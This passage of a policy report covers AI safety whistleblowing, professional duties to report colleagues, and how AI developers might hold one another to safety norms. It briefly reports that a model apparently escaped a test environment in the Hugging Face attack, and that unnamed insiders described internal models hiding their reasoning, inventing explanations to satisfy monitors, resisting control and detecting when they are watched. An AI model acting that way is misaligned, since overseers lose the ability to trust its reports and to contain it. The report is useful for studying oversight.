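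Under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, another of the four evaluators, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about what they called the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the members asked him to promise not to fire employees for sharing safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

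The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two other employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that tests had to move quickly so that models could ship on time. If the report is accurate, it weakens Neel Nanda's case for working quietly inside a company, at least at OpenAI.

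The letter set a deadline of 13 November. By the start of December, neither a reply from OpenAI nor an independent finding on the dismissals seems to have become public. The lawmakers were in the minority, so they couldn't force an answer. But the Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas from January.

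### "Adult mode" and earlier cases

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which would allow erotic conversations, and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies discriminating against him. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove that such a firing was retaliation. The timing is suspicious, but OpenAI might have fired her in the same month if its accusation were true.

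OpenAI also fired two researchers in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. The two, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, worked on its team on controlling very powerful AI. Aschenbrenner disputed the charge and said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

OpenAI did not cite criticism as the reason in any of these cases. That doesn't show whether it punishes critics, because a company that did so on good legal advice would also give other reasons. Finding out would require knowing whether OpenAI is more lenient with employees who break the same rules but haven't raised safety concerns, and only OpenAI has those records.

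### What staff say only anonymously

When he resigned, Jacob Coxon claimed that senior people at AI companies choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private, Axios reported. Some of his colleagues evidently agreed. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), in The Irish Times, quotes one Anthropic employee who wrote in an internal conversation, "Jacob took the group chat public." A dozen employees of AI companies told the article's reporters that staff had discussed how to warn the public in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners.

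International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* describes interviews that Axios published in November. Unnamed sources said that some internal models had concealed how they reached their answers, or had invented explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. They also said that the models had been difficult or even impossible to control in some tests. One researcher expected models smarter than people to "be able to trick us successfully".

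*AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports that its sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought people could keep control of much more capable models, while others wanted companies to pause training new ones. The article also describes a split between ordinary researchers and executives over how fast to go.

Insiders have made some of the same general points under their own names. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI said in September that models are getting better at noticing when people are watching them, which makes their real behaviour harder to test. But the anonymous sources also described how particular unreleased models had behaved, which they could hardly have done openly.

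Such details are hard to use because the sources are anonymous. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people, so the account is unlikely to rest on one person's grudge. But readers can't tell how many sources saw the tests themselves, or whether worried employees were more willing to talk. Representative Greg Casar, who led the letter to Altman, said the public deserved to hear from these employees directly, but the employees would probably want better legal protection first.

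### The four "Right to Warn" principles

The thirteen current and former employees who wrote the open letter of June 2024, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", tried to get such protection from the companies themselves. They argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight and that special corporate structures wouldn't fix this, as NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksander Madry* recalls. They asked companies to accept four principles:

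1. A company won't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or take away vested shares in retaliation for it.
2. It will set up a process through which employees can anonymously raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It won't retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

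Companies have adopted the first principle more readily than the others. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers, and Anthropic promised in its October 2024 safety policy that no such clause would stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

OpenAI took a step towards the second principle by creating a safety hotline for employees. According to a news report reposted by CapEdge in August 2024, Democratic lawmakers Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan asked Altman how the company was using the hotline and how it was following up on the concerns raised. But a company-run hotline doesn't give staff a route to an outside body. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that, of the companies it graded, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy.

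OpenAI says it supports the third principle, and Barak's posts suggest that some of its staff criticise the industry freely. No frontier developer appears to have accepted the fourth, which would require a company to let an employee reveal its secrets whenever she decided that its internal process had failed. The company would worry that she might be wrong, or might use a safety concern as cover for helping a competitor.

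### Why a serious danger may not be enough

A company can break a voluntary promise, so the signatories also needed legal protection. American employers can generally dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so a dismissed critic has to find a specific law that protects what she did.

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the dangers that worry AI researchers aren't illegal. Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face attack as an example. Suppose an employee had realised beforehand that OpenAI's model might break out of its test environment, and warned the government. It is unclear whether any law would have protected her, because she might not have been able to name a statute her company was breaking.

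The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. One federal act protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but it covers only government employees. Narrower laws protect private-sector workers who report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws also require a violation, though New York's doesn't.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, one of the narrower laws, may become more useful as AI companies sell shares to the public. It protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Anthropic is now listed. If it told investors that it had finished safety tests it had skipped, an employee who reported this to a federal agency could probably claim protection. An employee who reported a dangerous model probably couldn't if the company had told investors the truth about it.

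### California, Europe and Congress

California's SB 53 partly closes this gap, but its whistleblower section covers only employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing, managing or dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson, or an engineer without those duties, who learned of a skipped test might not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

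SB 53 protects a covered employee only if she reasonably believes that her company has violated the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". The term means the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that encourages emotional dependence, which was Barak's complaint about xAI, would be very unlikely to meet that standard.

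The law also limits its protection to reports made to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large frontier developers must also give covered staff an anonymous internal channel. Reports to journalists, the public or outside evaluators such as METR aren't covered. Even if everything Korbak says is true, SB 53 probably wouldn't protect what he told METR, though it might protect warnings he gave his managers about a catastrophic danger.

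Workers in the European Union have had a broader right since 2 August 2026, when the whistleblower directive began to cover breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects employees, contractors and former staff who learn of a breach through their work. They can report it inside the company or to the authorities. They can also go public if an official report brings no adequate response, usually within three months, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger.

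The directive still protects only reports about breaches of law. But the AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so neglecting that work can itself be a breach. The directive's bigger limitation is probably geographical, since many frontier researchers work in California under American contracts.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report dangers even when a company has broken no law. It would cover those who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific" danger. That threshold is much lower than California's. The bill would also bar companies from making employees agree in advance to settle retaliation disputes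 in private arbitration. This might matter as much as the definitions, because a court case would give the public a better chance of finding out why a company fired someone.

The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill covers contractors as well as current and former employees, and wouldn't pay whistleblowers a reward. Sayidali and colleagues think the bill is the strongest proposal so far, though they describe contractor protection as an improvement in a later version. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered that version in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

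The act was not yet law at the time of writing. Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block, and it was still pending on 5 November. Congress had not finished the defence bill by 1 December, so the amendment could still pass as part of it. Otherwise the act will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

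### Criticising a rival from public evidence

Suppose a researcher at company A posts that company B has released a powerful new model without publishing any safety results. She has no inside information and writes under her own name. Company B, an important customer of company A, complains, and company A fires her.

| Law | What it protects | Does it cover her post? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Reports by certain safety staff about their own company, to officials or people inside it | No |
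| EU whistleblower directive | Reports of breaches that a worker learns of through her job | Probably not, since she used public information |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Reports of AI dangers and violations, to the federal government or inside the company | Probably not, since she told the public |
| Defamation law | True statements, and opinions based on disclosed facts | Yes, but only if company B sues her |

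The constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect her job either, because it restricts the government, not private employers. California forbids employers to control their workers' political activities. That might help someone who had campaigned for a new AI law, but a complaint about one company's missing report isn't obviously political.

She might do better to write to California's Attorney General. If company B is a frontier developer, releasing a new model without a transparency report would violate SB 53. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected violations to the government, and courts have not confined it to violations by the employee's own company, so company A might break the law by firing her for the letter. It could still fire her for the post, so she would be safest writing to the Attorney General and posting nothing, though company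 B's customers might then never hear of the problem.

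## Can people be required to criticise their colleagues?

Written rules require doctors, lawyers and engineers to report dangerous or dishonest colleagues, mostly to an authority rather than to the public. Members of these older professions would probably approve of the researcher who writes to the Attorney General and posts nothing publicly.

### What professional codes demand

AI developers are most likely to belong to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) or IEEE, which began as a society of electrical engineers. The table compares the codes of ACM (2018) and IEEE with those of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) and the American Medical Association (AMA). It also includes the American Bar Association's Rule 8.3, a model rule that most states have adopted, according to ABA Journal's *Should it be an ethical obligation to report other lawyers?* (2023).

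| Code | What triggers the duty | Who should hear about it |
|---|---|---|
| ACM | Any sign of a system risk that might result in harm | Leaders first, then possibly outsiders |
| IEEE | Factors that might endanger the public or the environment | The code doesn't specify |
| NSPE | Knowledge of an alleged violation of the code | Professional bodies and, when relevant, public authorities |
| AMA | Knowledge or strong suspicion that a colleague's conduct threatens patients or breaks ethical or legal standards | Clinical authorities first, or the state licensing board if the danger is immediate |
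| ABA Rule 8.3 | Knowledge of a violation that raises a substantial question about another lawyer's honesty or fitness | The professional authority |

ACM's duty is the broadest. Its pre-2018 code covered dangers "in the work environment" that might cause "serious personal or social damage". The current version drops both limits, so it arguably extends to a rival's model. But almost every AI system shows some sign that it could cause harm, and a member can hardly report them all. ACM also warns that "capricious or misguided" reporting can itself do harm, and tells members to assess the situation carefully first. Members may disclose confidential evidence only to appropriate authorities, and only if it shows a breach of the law, an organisation's rules or the code.

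The IEEE Code of Ethics comes closest to requiring public criticism, because members promise to "disclose promptly" anything that might endanger the public, without any limit on whom they should tell. They also promise to offer honest criticism of technical work and not to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation.

The NSPE has stricter rules for engineers. They must not injure another engineer's reputation "maliciously or falsely", and must report anyone they believe guilty of unethical practice to "the proper authority". They may still give technical opinions in public on matters they understand. If an interested party has prompted or paid for a criticism, the engineer must first name that party and disclose any interest of her own. Boaz Barak did something similar when he said he worked for a competitor before criticising Grok.

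None of the five codes plainly requires anyone to denounce a colleague in public. This is partly to protect the accused, who may be innocent. It also protects the profession's reputation, and outsiders may reasonably suspect that the people who write the codes care about that.

### Do people do what the codes ask?

The best evidence comes from medicine. *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences* (DesRoches, Rao and colleagues, 2010) reports a survey of American doctors in seven specialties, which 1,891 of 2,938 eligible doctors answered. Only 64% completely agreed that doctors should report every significantly impaired or incompetent colleague. In the previous three years, 309 had first-hand knowledge of such a colleague at their own hospital, group or practice. About two-thirds of those 309 said they had reported the most recent one.

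Doctors who kept quiet had a reason to hide it, so the true rate of reporting is probably lower than the study found. But the researchers couldn't check whether the colleagues were incompetent, and some doctors may have mistaken a disagreement about treatment for incompetence.

About a third of the surveyed doctors who had a duty to report a colleague failed to do so. They made up about 5% of everyone surveyed, and most of the other 95% had nothing to report. Edward Langston, a trustee of the AMA, cited the 5% figure when he told American Medical News (2010) that the "vast majority" of doctors were doing the right thing. But Matthew Wynia of the AMA's ethics institute called the figures "jarring", according to Scientific American's *Many physicians fail to report incompetent or incapacitated colleagues*.

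DesRoches and colleagues also asked the 309 doctors whether they had kept quiet at any time in those three years, and why. The most common reason, given by 19%, was that they thought someone else was taking care of the problem. Another 15% expected nothing to happen, and 12% feared retribution. The first reason is the free-rider problem again. If three doctors know about a drunken surgeon and each independently has a two-in-three chance of reporting him, there is a 96% chance that at least one will. But if each leaves it to the other two, there may be no report at all, and extra witnesses won't help much.

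Doctors in small practices were much less likely to report a problem colleague. Of the doctors who knew about one, 44% in practices of one or two doctors had reported him, compared with 76% in hospitals and 77% in medical schools. DesRoches and colleagues suggest that doctors in small practices may not know the procedure, or may depend on other doctors for referrals. An AI researcher who might want a job at a rival company next year is in a similar position to a doctor who depends on referrals.

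This survey can't show whether the duty made anyone report, because it didn't compare doctors who had a duty with doctors who had none. A famous Illinois case, *In re Himmel* (1988), does show that a court can punish a professional for staying silent. James Himmel was a lawyer whose client had allegedly had money stolen from her by her previous lawyer. According to the Texas Center for Legal Ethics' *When is a lawyer required to report the misconduct or potential misconduct*, she asked Himmel not to report the theft, apparently because she thought a report would complicate his efforts to recover the money. The Illinois Supreme Court did not accept her request as an excuse and suspended him for a year.

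Writers on legal ethics generally say that Illinois lawyers reported one another much more often after the decision, which suggests that a penalty can change behaviour in a way that urging doesn't. But frightened lawyers may also report trivial matters to protect themselves, so a rise in reports is good only if enough of them are justified.

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional software developers 11 short stories about ethical decisions and asked how they would respond. They told some participants to consider the ACM code and compared their responses with a control group's. They observed no effect from the code.

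The participants only imagined what they would do, and nobody threatened to punish them for a bad answer. The experiment is therefore little guide to how a duty with penalties would work, though it gives reason to doubt that a well-written code will be enough. A slightly more hopeful result was that participants who already knew a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would engage in it, according to the research blog It Will Never Work in Theory (2022). The sample was very small, and people who follow such stories may be more scrupulous to begin with. If the effect is real, public criticism could influence developers who never read a code, by giving them an example to avoid.

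### Why some duties have force

A reporting duty is easy to ignore if it lacks the features that Himmel's had. Illinois could suspend his licence, it had a disciplinary body to which he could have reported the other lawyer, and he knew about a specific and serious offence.

Lawyers took some time to find a clear trigger for the duty. *Reputation and the Rules* recounts that their earlier rule covered every disciplinary violation and that the ABA found it effectively unenforceable. In 1983 the ABA therefore limited the duty to serious violations. The Colorado Supreme Court also stresses in its guidance that the rule applies to what a lawyer knows, not what she merely suspects. When ACM revised its code in 2018, by contrast, it broadened the duty by removing the word "serious".

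The computing societies are also poor places to send a report about an AI company. IEEE's *Ethics Reporting Line* does not accept complaints about other organisations, including members' employers, and advises members with such concerns to consult a lawyer or the employer. Someone who promised IEEE to disclose dangers promptly must therefore find someone else to tell.

ACM accepts complaints about its members, but not about companies. Under its enforcement procedures, ACM may decline a complaint if another organisation has a more substantial interest in the matter or a government is already investigating. Many disputes about AI safety would meet at least one of these conditions. ACM also expects everyone involved to keep the proceedings confidential, so a researcher who complained to ACM and then posted about the proceedings could break the code herself.

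ACM's heaviest penalty is expulsion. An AI researcher whom ACM expelled could keep working, whereas a doctor who loses her licence has to stop treating patients. Even in engineering, many people who work for manufacturers need no licence.

AI developers have no licence to lose, and the bodies that could receive reports about them are new. Neither California's office for incident reports nor its Attorney General disciplines individual researchers for keeping quiet. Some triggers for reporting are now fairly clear, such as whether a large frontier developer in California has published the safety report that the law requires. But competent researchers disagree about whether a model is "unsafe", so a duty to report everything unsafe would probably work about as well as the lawyers' old rule.

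A government could create a licence for AI researchers, but the body that granted it would decide who may work in the field, and established members might use that power for their own benefit. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code once barred engineers from bidding against one another on price, until federal courts struck down the ban under antitrust law.

### What American law lets the government make people say

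The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. ACM is a private body, so it could in principle expel members who fail to criticise a careless company. If a state wanted to fine them, three court decisions would matter most.

An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, but he didn't mention that they might have to pay court costs. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the US Supreme Court allowed the state to discipline him for the omission. It held that a state may require a seller to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of his own services, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Several lower courts have since accepted other purposes, such as protecting health.

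*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) showed how narrow this permission is. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice saying the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this was probably unconstitutional. The notice concerned the state's services, not the centres' own, and abortion was a controversial subject. California could also have publicised its services itself. The Court refused to treat professional speech as a separate category with less protection, so licensing AI researchers would not let a state dictate which opinions they express.

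The third case, *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), involved a California law that required large social media companies to tell the state how they defined and moderated content such as hate speech and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that this requirement was probably unconstitutional too, because companies would have had to describe their practices in the state's contentious categories and so give an opinion about those categories. California later agreed in a settlement not to enforce the requirement.

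Now compare two statements that a state might want an AI company to publish:

- "We did not test this model for help with biological weapons before we released it."
- "Our competitor's model is not safe enough to release."

The first is a fact about the company's own product. A court would probably apply *Zauderer* and uphold the requirement if it served a good purpose and wasn't too burdensome. The second is an opinion about someone else's product on a subject that experts dispute. A court would probably apply strict scrutiny, so the state would have to show that it had a compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it. The state would struggle to meet that standard, because it could instead order the competitor to publish its test results, or test the model itself and issue a warning.

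Developers could also challenge some requirements to disclose facts about their own models. A developer could argue that having to rate its model's "catastrophic risk" forces it to take a side in a public controversy, much as X argued about hate speech. A requirement to list the tests and their results would be easier to defend than one to call the model safe or dangerous.

Requiring researchers to tell a regulator privately what they know about a dangerous practice is less like compelling a public statement than like making doctors report suspected child abuse or witnesses testify, which the law already does. The three decisions don't settle how courts would treat such a duty, but it is probably the strongest form of compulsion that a state could apply to individual researchers.

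### A narrow duty to report

A duty that tried to learn from these codes and cases might read as follows:

> If anyone who works for a frontier developer knows that a frontier developer has falsely told the public or a regulator that it carried out a safety test or safeguard, she must report this to a designated public body within 14 days. She must state the facts, how she knows them and whom she works for. She need not give an opinion or report anything the body has confirmed it already knows.

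The knowledge requirement comes from the lawyers' rule, and the disclosure of the speaker's interest comes from the engineers'. The last sentence is there because of the doctors who thought someone else was taking care of the problem. Under it, an employee could rely on a colleague's report only after the body had confirmed receiving it.

Some of the earlier disputes show what this duty would cover. Anyone at xAI who knew in July 2025 that the company hadn't done the testing its adviser described would have had to report it. The duty would not have covered Barak's worry about emotional dependence or Jacob Coxon's fear of the race between companies, because both were judgements. OpenAI's staff would have had to report poor monitoring of new models only if OpenAI had claimed to be monitoring them properly.

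The draft's wording covers every frontier developer, but it would rarely apply to a rival because outsiders normally can't know which tests a company skipped. The main exception is someone who has changed jobs and remembers what her old employer did. In practice, the draft would mostly require people to report their own company, and criticism of peers would remain voluntary.

If employees can be fined for silence but not for honest mistakes, they will report anything doubtful. As an invented example, say the duty covers 5,000 people. If they had to report suspicions, and 2% of them wrongly suspected something each year, the body would receive 100 false alarms. If they had to report only breaches they knew of, and 0.2% were mistaken, it would receive ten. The stricter rule would also miss some real breaches, but a small body that has to investigate 100 false alarms may miss some too.

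Malicious reports are a separate danger. *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting* describes a survey of doctors about the reviews that hospitals conduct when someone questions a doctor's competence. Of the roughly 120 who answered, 62% said that hospitals applied the process inconsistently, and only 28% said they were always informed when somebody filed a report. One wrote, "Chair targets enemies". The survey was small and may have attracted doctors with grievances, and it can't show how often reports are malicious. Still, AI companies have much more money at stake than most feuding doctors, and a company could encourage its staff to file large numbers of complaints against a competitor. The body should therefore know who filed each report, even if it conceals the name from others. Before publishing a finding, it should let the accused company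 respond. Knowingly filing a false report should be an offence, as it is under the AMA's rule.

A duty to report can protect an employee from retaliation, because she can tell her manager that she had no choice, which makes her look less disloyal than someone who volunteered. But if her company can fire her for reporting and the state can fine her for staying silent, the duty only makes her position worse. A state should not impose the duty on anyone whom whistleblower law doesn't protect. That would currently exempt many people at AI companies.

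Some people would also bear more of the risk than others. Among doctors who knew of a problem colleague, 45% of those trained abroad reported the colleague, compared with 73% of those trained in the United States. DesRoches and colleagues wondered whether outsiders feel more vulnerable to retribution. A researcher whose visa depends on her employer has good reason to feel that way, so a uniform fine for silence would burden her more than a colleague with a secure right to stay. It might be fairer to apply the requirement first to senior managers and the people who sign off on safety tests, who have the best information and usually the most power to protect themselves.

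Under Rule 8.3, lawyers need not report another lawyer's misconduct if they must keep the information confidential for a client. Vincent Johnson, a law professor, told the ABA Journal that this exception removes the duty to report "in a huge range of cases", since lawyers usually learn about misconduct while representing someone. Another professor, Keith Swisher, would require lawyers to at least ask their clients for permission to report. That wouldn't help much in AI, where the employee would have to ask the company she wanted to report.

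Confidentiality agreements cover most of what an AI researcher knows about her company's safety tests, so the duty would have little effect if they overrode it. The ACM and NSPE codes allow some exceptions to confidentiality, but a professional society can't release its members from their contracts. A legislature could release them for reports to the designated body, and it could limit the exception to whether a test was run or a safeguard was put in place, leaving the technical details confidential.

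## Can AI companies hold one another to safety norms?

An AI company risks less than an employee does when it criticises a careless competitor, and it can also refuse to sell to the competitor, buy from it or work with it. But each company would prefer to leave the effort to others, and competition law limits what companies may do together.

### Why careful companies may stay silent

In an invented example, six companies build powerful models, and five of them are careful. If the sixth has a serious accident, each of the other five will lose $100 million, because customers will trust AI less and governments will restrict every company. Each careful company that publicly criticises the sixth lowers the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points, at a cost to itself of $4 million in staff time, legal advice and lost goodwill.

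A company that speaks alone gives up 4 to reduce its own expected loss by 2, so it would rather keep quiet, even though its criticism is worth 10 to the five companies together. If all five speak, the chance of an accident falls by 10 percentage points, and each company gains 10 and gives up 4, for a net gain of 6. But a company that stays silent while the other four speak gains 8 and gives up nothing. Each company therefore does better by leaving the criticism to the others, and none will speak if they all reason this way.

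In this example, a company always does better by 2 if it stays silent, so a penalty on silence larger than 2 makes speaking out the better choice. The table shows what a careful company gains or loses, and the last column includes a penalty of 3.

| Other careful companies that speak | It speaks | It stays silent | It stays silent and pays the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| All four | 6 | 8 | 5 |

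Imposing the penalty is also costly, though. A company that cancels a profitable contract to punish a partner for staying silent bears the whole cost, while all five companies share the benefit, so the free-rider problem returns. A threat that works costs little, because every company speaks out and none has to be punished. But once a company has stayed silent, the others may do better to forgive it, and a company that expects forgiveness won't take the threat seriously. Companies that will deal with each other for years have some reason to carry out a threat anyway, because doing so makes their next threat more believable.

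The example also assumes that every critic does the same amount of good. Suppose instead that the careless company ignores criticism until all five have spoken, and then cuts the risk by 10 points. A company that expects the other four to speak would now give up 4 to gain 10, so it would join them. This is the stag hunt that Bagiński and Buteau describe. The obstacle is that the companies lack confidence in one another, and they could overcome it with a joint statement that nobody publishes until all five have signed.

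### When a rival's scandal is good for business

A critic may also win customers from the company it criticises. If that new business is worth *g*, criticising a dangerous rival is worth *g* + 2 − 4 to a company acting alone. The company will therefore speak out if *g* is more than 2, even if nobody penalises silence.

But the new business gives listeners a reason to doubt the critic. If the rival is safe, criticism prevents no accident and is worth only *g* − 4. A company with a *g* between 2 and 4 therefore gains only if the rival is dangerous, so listeners can treat its criticism as some evidence of danger. If *g* is above 4, the company gains either way, and listeners learn nothing from its criticism until it shows them evidence. This assumes that customers react equally to true and false criticism. If they punish critics who turn out to be wrong, a company can profit from criticism and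 still deserve to be believed.

Whether a scandal sends customers to a competitor or drives them away from the whole industry depends partly on how alike they think the companies are. In experiments reported in *When Will a Brand Scandal Spill Over, and How Should Competitors Respond?* (2006), the marketing researchers Michelle Roehm and Alice Tybout found that a scandal was more likely to damage a whole product category when the brand involved was typical of it, and more likely to damage a particular competitor when the two brands were similar. Denying that it had the same problem could help a competitor if the scandal had already spread to it, but could backfire if the scandal hadn't.

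Most people probably think of ChatGPT first when they think of AI, so a scandal at OpenAI would probably hurt Anthropic and Google too. A scandal at xAI might hurt them less, because xAI has marketed Grok as less restrained than other chatbots. This may help explain why other developers were so quiet about Grok's sexualised images. They had little to lose from the scandal, and announcing that their own models would never produce such images might have made customers wonder whether they could. But Roehm and Tybout studied consumer brands, and a bank choosing an AI supplier will presumably look more closely than a shopper does.

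If these findings apply to AI, a company has most reason to restrain the competitors that resemble it, but criticising them in public is most likely to damage the company itself. It would do better to complain to them privately. Criticising a competitor that nobody confuses with it is safer, but the company has less reason to do so.

### Ways to make carelessness costly

A joint statement spreads the burden of criticizing a company among its signatories, and the company can't easily dismiss it as one competitor's marketing. But all the signatories have to agree on the wording, which "Pacing the Frontier" achieved by not accusing any company.

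A published comparison names individual companies and gives customers information they can act on. OpenAI and Anthropic produced one in 2025 when they tested each other's models, and the Future of Life Institute grades the larger companies. Several developers could also pay an outside evaluator to test every model on the market. They would have to sign a contract in advance, because each would prefer that the others paid.

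Refusing to supply or work with a careless company directly threatens its revenue. Nvidia, for example, could sell chips only to developers that publish safety tests. This could have a large effect by itself because many developers depend on Nvidia's chips, but Nvidia would lose sales and might drive customers to other chip makers. During the image scandal, xAI's suppliers did not publicly threaten to stop doing business with it.

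An industry body can make safety a condition of membership. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded one, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. But the threat of expulsion deters only companies that value their membership, and it can't deter a careless company that never joined.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes an easier method in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he claims, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. This is a little like peer criticism, but the critics are people the careless company has just tried to hire, and they risk very little by being frank. The method also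 doesn't require the companies to agree on anything.

Amodei doesn't name a company that changed or a practice it adopted, so his claim is hard to check. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which could mislead the companies they rejected. He objects more fundamentally to what Amodei calls the "race to the top", in which Anthropic competes for business while setting an example on safety. Amodei admits that the example is more powerful when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate, so he doesn't believe the example justifies the acceleration.

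### Could an insurer police its members?

An insurer that covered all six companies in the example would have to pay for the accident, so it would have a direct reason to make the careless company improve. Insurers often charge risky customers more, inspect them and refuse to cover those who ignore safety rules. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when such measures make an industry safer.

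Insurance can also increase the danger, because someone who knows that an insurer will pay has less reason to be careful. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurance therefore reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections and conditions prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Trout thinks this is most likely for catastrophes that hurt people who never bought the product. A company has a reason to avoid hurting its customers, but not necessarily strangers. The threat of a lawsuit may not be enough either, because a company can't lose more than it owns, however much damage it does.

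Trout wants legislators to design an insurance requirement that leads the largest developers to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (owned by its customers). It would cover catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. A developer couldn't satisfy the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary. Trout notes that competing insurers have sometimes set premiums too low to win business, or encouraged customers to take safety measures just for show, and a single insurer would at least have no competitor to undercut.

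The mutual could remove much of the free-rider problem. Suppose that an accident at the sixth company would lead to claims of 600, or 100 for each of the mutual's six members. The mutual spends 12 on inspectors, or 2 per member, and they lower the chance of an accident by 10 percentage points. Each careful member then pays 2 to reduce its expected claims by 10. No member can leave the others to pay for the inspectors, because the law requires it to be insured. The inspectors can also demand records that a competitor would never see.

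The moral hazard also appears in this invented example. Without insurance, the sixth company would owe all 600, if it had the money. As a member it pays only 100, so the mutual has to give the company another reason to be careful, by raising its premium or threatening to drop it. If no developer may operate without insurance, the threat of being dropped is very powerful, but it would also let five companies put a sixth out of business.

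Trout doesn't expect such a mutual to form without government intervention. His proposal deserves some caution because he works for an AI insurance firm, though he says the firm did not fund the article. A new mutual would have no record of AI catastrophes to help it set premiums. It would also have little financial reason to prevent damage beyond what it could pay for, and the disasters that most worry people like Jacob Coxon would cost far more than that. But the idea has some precedent, since American nuclear operators already own a mutual insurer.

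### Amodei's three steps

In September 2026, Amodei made the most prominent attempt so far to get developers to restrain one another. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic if the AI agents had been more capable. He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

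1. Each frontier developer gives third-party evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. These "embedded" evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise be an obstacle.
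3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei put it first because companies can't trust a promise to slow down unless someone can verify it. In the model by Askell and colleagues, reliable verification would raise *p*, a company's confidence that its competitor is taking care.

Amodei thought it would be a mistake to dismiss the attack as one company's failure, and he didn't use it to criticise OpenAI. He pointed out that less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic and asked every frontier developer "to act as if OAI-HF had happened to them" (OAI-HF is his abbreviation for the attack). This was fair to OpenAI and probably made it easier for Sam Altman to agree. But if every company shares the blame for an accident, the company that had it loses less from its carelessness.

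Altman promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too, while Musk replied only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Amodei and Musk seem to agree more on the general message than on policy. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Keeping capabilities from the public would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the agents ran mostly on a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

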